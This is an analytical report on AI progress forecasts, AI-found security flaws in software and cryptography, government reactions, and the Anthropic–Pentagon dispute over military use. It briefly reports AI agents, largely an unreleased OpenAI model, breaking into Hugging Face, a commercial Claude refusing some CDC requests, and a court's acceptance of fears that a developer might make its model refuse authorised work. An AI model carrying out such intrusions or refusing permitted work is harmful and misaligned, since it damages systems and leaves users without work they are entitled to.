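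In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of a runaway feedback loop in AI research over the next three years at 10% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, puts the same feedback loop at over 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better software is enough. In the faster scenario, AI finds ever more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data, and makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely, and his median date for full automation is 2040. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

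A much larger panel gave later dates. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists in April and May about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, is on sale, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The median date for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, was 2047.

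The panel's dates are not directly comparable with those for a superhuman AI researcher. A company could automate its own research long before anyone sold an affordable AI that was better than professionals in every office job, and Cotra's argument requires only the first. The panel's answers also became outdated quickly. Its experts expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

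Other forecasts made the same mistake on a larger scale. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which AI researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd found that only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. But forecasters who expected little effect on economic output and employment by now were right.

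This record is a reason to take the earlier dates seriously, but it provides little evidence about who would hold power afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI research has a 50% chance of becoming automated by 2028. If it does, suppose the chance of a tenfold speed-up is 40%, the chance that one company then stays far ahead is 30%, and the chance that no government steps in first is 30%. The chance of all four is then 1.8%, or 0.7% if the first figure is 20%. The last two figures matter as much as the date, but forecasts of AI's capabilities don't address them. Forecasts can help governments decide whether to prepare now, and Erdil and Kokotajlo agree on that question despite their different dates.

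### Institutions as the bottleneck

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects on society, because people and organisations change more slowly than the technology. They reject the belief, common among AI company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics, that superintelligence would remove this limit. They also reject the opposite tendency to treat existing institutions as fixed and make technology fit around them.

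Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. They then ask how to test drugs faster without losing the protection that trials provide. They think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform.

They take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously but doubt the usual measures of it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on most tests, which use tasks with easily checked answers, and its performance on open-ended work. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that the agents produced. Their criticism of forecasts based on benchmarks is fair, and it also applies to some of Todd's examples. It weakens METR's estimate less, because that estimate concerns the actual pace of progress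 at a company.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping them from people who would misuse them, or on alignment alone. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. If they are right about availability, a single company would find it harder to gain the kind of monopoly Cotra describes.

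Their argument clearly applies to the military, because an army has to buy equipment, retrain its staff and change its procedures before a better model makes much difference. The Free Press Journal quotes a similar warning that these changes may take longer than the West's lead over China lasts. A company that wanted to turn its lead into weapons would face some of the same delays, since it would still need a factory to build any drone it designed.

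Slow institutions are a weaker protection against attacks that need no one's cooperation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need a ministry to adopt them first. Slowness may even help the attacker. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the US Navy's first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI found a way to track such submarines next year, the navy might need a decade to build something better, even if its own AI designed the replacement quickly.

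## Security discoveries by AI companies and the response of governments

In 2026, AI companies twice found serious weaknesses in technology that much of the world depends on. First, an Anthropic model found thousands of flaws in widely used software. Then Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Five dates help show how quickly companies and governments acted in each case: when the company discovered the weakness, when it told a government, when the public found out, when officials responded, and when someone repaired the weakness.

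### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it was not releasing to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that build or defend essential software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and all were headquartered in the United States.

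By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Another flaw was in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site.

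Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and use. Its figures for high- and critical-severity flaws show how much work remains after a model finds something:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| Security experts checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
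| They confirmed that it was real and this severe | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the project's maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers patched it | 75 |

The model overrated severity fairly often, since experts confirmed its rating for only 62% of the flaws they checked. If that rate holds for the rest, about 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws are as serious as the model rated them. Anthropic sent 175 of the 530 reported flaws to the maintainers without checking them, at the maintainers' request.

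Maintainers had patched only 14% of the reported flaws. Many had received their reports recently, and Anthropic had probably missed some patches that nobody announced. But some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this presumably leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed yet, in which case the true average is longer. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

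### How governments reacted to Mythos

Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee on 4 June that Mythos should not have surprised anyone. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best models would score 87% on a software engineering test by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos scored 93%. AI agents had also been finding unknown flaws in real software since 2024. Meserole said policymakers were relatively unaware of this trend.

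This account suits the developers because it implies that governments were slow, not that companies were reckless. The earlier discoveries support it. But a modest gain on a test can accompany a much larger one in practice, as Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests, so the number of flaws might still have surprised officials who had followed the test scores.

In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* notes that the statement named no AI company. The alliance told executives to make sure their defences would work in a real incident.

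About two weeks before the warning, the US Commerce Department had taken the more forceful step of putting export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* argues that such measures encourage rivals to find ways around American companies. The Japanese company Sakana AI was already advertising a product that switches between publicly available models, which it said offered similar performance without the risk of export controls.

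Glasswing's partners were fixing software within weeks of the April announcement, while the strongest official responses came around two months after it. The government could stop a company from selling a model, but that did not fix the software. In August, more than 100 companies warned, much as the Five Eyes had, that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

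### The weaknesses in cryptography

Public-key cryptography lets a customer's browser and a bank's website agree on a secret key even if someone records every message between them. Its security depends on a mathematical problem that is too hard to solve in any useful time. For RSA, one of the two most common kinds, the problem is to find the two large prime numbers whose product is a known number. The other kind uses a problem about points on an elliptic curve. A large quantum computer could solve both, so the US standards agency NIST has published replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Most rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

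In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how its AI model found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new post-quantum standard, and a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data in bulk. Claude spent about 60 hours on the HAWK research, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattices. One described new ways for a quantum computer to attack the post-quantum standards, but Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. None of these results threatened systems in use.

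The more serious findings were secret. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, it said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said this was not "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies backed the call the same day. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

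Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Britain therefore seems to have got the news second-hand, even though it is a close ally with its own code-breaking agency. Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA about who had made the discovery.

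In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies did not say which algorithms the weaknesses affected, or how and exactly when they had found them.

### What remains unbroken

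*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects experts' guesses about which algorithms are affected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the findings and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use this word differently from most people.

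Cryptographers call an algorithm broken if someone finds an attack clearly faster than the best one previously known, even if nobody could carry it out. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve with an ordinary computer takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, or roughly 11 trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. An attack a million times faster would still take about 11 million years, yet cryptographers would be right to call the curve broken and to worry about the next improvement. To finish in one year, an attack would have to be about 11 trillion times faster than the best known one.

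The discoveries still appear to be some way from a practical attack. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys, a standard size. The NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to the new standards, so the agency probably does not know of a practical attack on it. Anthropic's July attack on AES covered seven rounds of scrambling, while the version in use has at least ten.

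Both companies say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards. But Soghoian points out that NIST seemed to be responding to Anthropic's published lattice papers and did not mention the secret findings.

A weakness in encryption can do harm before anyone can exploit it, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. If a diplomatic message sent in 2029 has to stay secret for ten years, its encryption has to withstand every attack that exists by 2039. This is the best reason to move to new encryption quickly, even though there is no immediate threat. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official quoted by Soghoian, calls the move a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

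### The reported request for a pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) states that the agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with it.

Reuters then cited sources who said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had stopped in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources also said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a "first look" at significant findings.

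These accounts rely on unnamed sources and don't fully agree. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI mentions restricted access and new safeguards but no pause. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

According to VandeHei, intelligence officials worry that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to make decisions about such research. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argued in Fortune for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The joint statement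 cites Goldwasser with approval, which suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI were less comfortable with a pause than Altman's remark implies.

One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison probably overstates the setback, since Anthropic could keep improving its models in every other way.

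Whether a pause makes sense depends on which research it stops. Turning a theoretical weakness in the old algorithms into a working attack creates something worth stealing and does little for defenders, who have already been advised to replace those algorithms. Testing the new algorithms helps defenders more because everyone is about to depend on them, and a pause that stopped this testing could leave a flaw for someone else to find. A July post quoted by Willison (2026) argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing which new ones to trust.

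Another problem with the proposed "first look" is that the NSA, whose job includes breaking other countries' codes, may have a reason to keep secret a flaw that the public would want fixed. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community already sees the agency as a malicious actor.

### Comparing the dates

| Step | Software flaws | Weaknesses in cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Before 7 April 2026 | In "recent months"; exact dates withheld |
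| Notice to a government | Unclear | Private talks since the summer |
| Public notice | 7 April, by Anthropic | 2 December, by US agencies |
| Official response | Export controls and the Five Eyes warning, around June | Reported pause at Anthropic from October; NSA advisory on 2 December |
| Repair | 75 of 530 reported open-source flaws patched by 22 May | Companies' own systems by mid-2027; US agencies by 2035 |

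The public learned of the software flaws before governments took their main steps. In the cryptography case, if Reuters' sources are right, the NSA had persuaded Anthropic to stop work about two months before the public heard anything. Companies made the discoveries in both cases, but in the second the government moved quickly and strongly influenced what happened next.

VandeHei describes even stronger government control. He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, in what he calls something like "a secret regulatory regime". This is one journalist's reporting, but if correct, it is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies have escaped state control.

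The government still depended on the companies to tell it what they had found. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. The experts ranked better sharing of information and incidents second, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, so they have an interest in such priorities, but the two cases also suggest that informal sharing is unreliable.

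Repair was the slowest step in both cases. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. The executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to move the rest, although NIST has promised a faster timetable. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to swap algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness, since researchers expect attacks to keep improving.

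The discoveries owed more to the industry as a whole than to any one company. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography, and VandeHei reports that Google was also progressing faster than expected, though to a lesser extent. The decision to give Mythos Preview to software companies first depended more on Anthropic itself, since another developer might simply have sold the model.

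### Security through restraint

A developer can also affect security by limiting what its models can do or who may use them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first. OpenAI and Anthropic had commercial reasons to appear careful, because both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

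The Chinese company Moonshot went further and removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Moonshot published the new model's weights on 4 November, so others can try to train it on the removed material.

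Other models never reach the public. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than those they sell, and that many of their employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face, which supports Anthropic's point.

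Holding back a model allows time for repairs only until a rival releases something similar. Anthropic predicted in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Barry estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which would make an equivalent publicly available in October or November 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared at about that time, although its score on one hacking test doesn't show that it can match Mythos Preview at finding new flaws.

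Six or seven months may be too short to fix the flaws. Anthropic said in May that it had been scanning open-source projects for "the last few months". If that means three months, it was reporting about 177 serious flaws a month. At that rate, it would need about 22 months to report the 3,900 it expected to be real. Maintainers would then have to write patches, and users would have to install them. AI could speed up much of this work, but the value of restraint depends on how fast people fix the flaws in the meantime.

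A developer that limits access to a model also determines who is protected first. A large software company with access to Mythos Preview could fix its own products, while a hospital without access had to wait for its suppliers to fix theirs. Anthropic said it would expand the programme with the help of the US and allied governments, which leaves other governments to rely on the patches that reach them.

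### Could a government have known first?

Governments have been years ahead of academic researchers in cryptography before. In 1970, James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ realised that public-key cryptography was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks devised what is essentially RSA in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three other academics announced RSA in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997.

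A second secret, differential cryptanalysis, took longer to be published. It attacks a cipher by tracking how small differences between messages change as the cipher scrambles them. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990. In 1994, Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed that the company's designers had known of it by 1974, while working on the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. They had made the cipher resistant to the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, had kept the reason secret. So the present episode is not the first time a company has discovered something important about codes and the NSA has influenced what the public heard.

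An intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography before academics did, but anyone relying on published work in 1980 would have credited the academics. The evidence from 2026 has the same bias, because AI companies announce many of their discoveries while intelligence agencies keep theirs secret. If the NSA had found the weaknesses years ago, the public record might look much the same. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether it did.

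The available clues about whether government agencies already knew are weak. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but an agency that had secretly made it earlier would also have reason to say that. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to find and remove several algorithms, none of which it had approved for the most sensitive US systems. The lack of approval could reflect secret knowledge or ordinary caution. The government's apparent alarm is better evidence that it was surprised, though it could also have been alarmed that others were about to learn something it already knew.

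Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese may well "have things privately that are really, really good".

If the United States government was already secretly ahead of the companies, their discoveries would have given it no new ability to read other people's messages. They might even have taken away an existing one, because the warnings they prompted are now pushing the whole world to replace the weak algorithms.

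## Disputes between AI companies and governments over military use

Cases where a developer openly refuses something a government wants are a better test of who prevails. The two best-known cases involve suppliers to Maven, the targeting system the United States later used in Iran.

### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven, saying that Google should not be in "the business of war", and some resigned. In June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but said it would still work with armed forces in other areas.

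Maven kept growing under Palantir and other suppliers, so the protest probably did no more than delay the Pentagon. It changed Google's behavior only temporarily. Google dropped the pledge about weapons in February 2025, and a year later it was one of the candidates to replace Anthropic.

Google was easy to replace partly because Maven was still an experiment. Claude was much harder to remove because the military already relied on it when the dispute began.

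### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side contested. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public, and by January 2026 allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without human approval.

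In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows practices that existing law did not anticipate. For example, an agency might lawfully buy millions of records of people's movements, which it could then use AI to turn into a profile of each person.

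In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services. On 24 February, he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. He also said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since it makes little sense to call Claude a security risk while treating it as essential enough to requisition.

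Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

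Hegseth signed the formal supply-chain-risk decision on 3 March. The next day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said "we are very close here".

### Claude stays in the war

The war on Iran began the day after the ban, and the military kept using Claude. Civilian agencies could drop Anthropic's models quickly, and the Treasury, for example, had removed them by the end of the following week. On March 5 or 6 (published accounts differ), the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove them, or until about the start of September.

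The Pentagon missed that deadline. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon would soon move its classified work off Anthropic's models too. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean summary of a BBC report. The summary attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

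That was 220 days after Trump's order. The first 38 days of the war, which involved 13,000 targets, ended about two months before the report that the Pentagon was still testing replacements. The Pentagon has admitted that it was "single-threaded" on one vendor, meaning it had no ready substitute. Its own vetting may be part of the reason, since Anthropic's clearance to support top-secret work took 18 months. The Pentagon has since made agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, so a refusal by any one of them should matter less.

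Anthropic did not stop any known military operation, and it probably couldn't have. Its limits on Claude's use existed only in contracts. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model already on military systems. The limits also didn't cover Claude's known work in Iran, where, according to the military, people approved the strikes. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The dispute therefore doesn't show what would happen if a company tried to withdraw a model during a war.

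A developer has much more control over a model that runs on servers it manages, which is how Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June.

Training gives a developer some influence even over a model it can no longer reach. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that anyone meant harm. The case shows that a model's training can hinder a government's work even when no one at the company decides to interfere.

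### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A defence procurement law that began as a 2010 provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the label and both bans | 8 April: left the label in force |
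| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Practical effect | Blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep it out of defence work |

In California, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had punished it without a fair process. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim and argued that the company might tamper with a future version. It also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its argument rested only on distrust of the company. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's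 order exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

The appeals court deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April, it weighed the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing military AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Henderson later dissented from the ruling. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude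 to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion.

The rulings can coexist because they concern different laws and penalties. But the judges disagree about how much evidence the government needs. Lin looked for a concrete reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model and found none, while Katsas accepted a reasonable fear of sabotage as enough. Katsas's standard gives the government a great deal of power, because nobody can fully inspect what training has put into a model, so a government could reasonably fear tampering by almost any developer it is in a dispute with.

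On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. By the start of December, the Pentagon had replaced Claude, so a victory might clear Anthropic's name without restoring the work.

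### What the refusal and the punishment achieved

Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, and the Pentagon turned to new suppliers. Whether the refusal affected security depends on what those suppliers accepted. If they allow a use that Anthropic prohibited, the refusal only changed which company's model is used. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or force a company to comply. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but in a personal capacity.

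Sam Altman said at the time that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. If Altman's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted something close to Anthropic's limits within hours of punishing Anthropic for them. The dispute would then have been less about the two uses than about whether the company or the government decides what counts as either use.

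Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of penalties could cost it "multiple billions" of dollars in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the maximum value of the two-year agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with worries about the label, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The California court suspended the penalties after a month, so the estimate was never tested. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen in the meantime.

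The government also still wanted Anthropic's help. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the label in court, White House officials were talking with Amodei about cooperating on Mythos. News outlets reported that month that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model. A developer that offers a unique capability has some protection from its government, but only until a rival matches it.

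### Who was constraining whom?

Trump and Hegseth described the dispute as an attempt by unelected executives to control the armed forces. This argument has some merit, because voters can replace a president but not Amodei, and Congress can ban a military use that it considers dangerous. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to a limit. If so, an officer facing a sudden attack might have had to wait for a company's permission. The America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

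Anthropic's supporters believe the government coerced the company over limits the Pentagon had already accepted. The Pentagon had used Claude under these limits for about two years, praised its performance and given Anthropic a high security clearance. Lin found no record of concern that Anthropic was a supply chain risk before the dispute became public, and no evidence that it had sought a role in operations beyond its usage limits. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked law when it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement.

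A government that has accepted a term once can reject it later, and the Pentagon had good reason to worry about depending on one supplier. Insisting on new terms and buying elsewhere was ordinary purchasing, and Lin upheld its right to do that. The order against contractors went much further. It would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to do its accounts, which has nothing to do with who controls a weapon. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats this distinction as the centre of the ruling. The coercion reading therefore fits the penalties better, while the worry about unelected companies is a sound reason not to depend on any one of them.

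### Other ways a state can put pressure on a developer

The US government has at least four ways to influence AI developers without taking over a company, and it has used each of them in some form.

| Means | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Hegseth's order of January 2026 to put "any lawful use" in AI contracts | A company can give up the business |
| Export controls | Controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Anthropic cut off American customers too |
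| Emergency production powers | President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report large training runs and safety tests | Courts have not settled whether it could force a company to retrain a model |
| Sites and energy | The Energy Department's choice in July 2025 of four federal sites for AI data centres and power plants | Construction takes years, and companies can build on private land |

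Procurement gives a government less leverage than it seems when a company earns most of its money elsewhere. Export controls affect the rest of the company's business, and so do government decisions about land and power, because a developer that cannot expand its data centres will fall behind. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

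These powers work best as threats, because a state that uses them against a leading developer also weakens a supplier it may need. This is probably one reason the government kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the ban.

### Chinese developers and their state

No leading Chinese AI developer is widely known to have publicly refused to work with China's armed forces. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and government policy encourages civilian companies to share technology with the military. In June 2025, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. This accusation comes from a rival government, but a company in DeepSeek's position would find it hard to refuse a request for such help.

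Chinese companies have seen what can follow public criticism of the government. In October 2020, Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma attacked China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later, the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and in 2021 they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. Alibaba, which now develops the Qwen models, accepted the fine. Anthropic's treatment was uncomfortably similar, but it could sue its government during a war and win most of its claims in one court, whereas a Chinese developer has no comparable chance of overturning a decision that China's leaders describe as a matter of national security.

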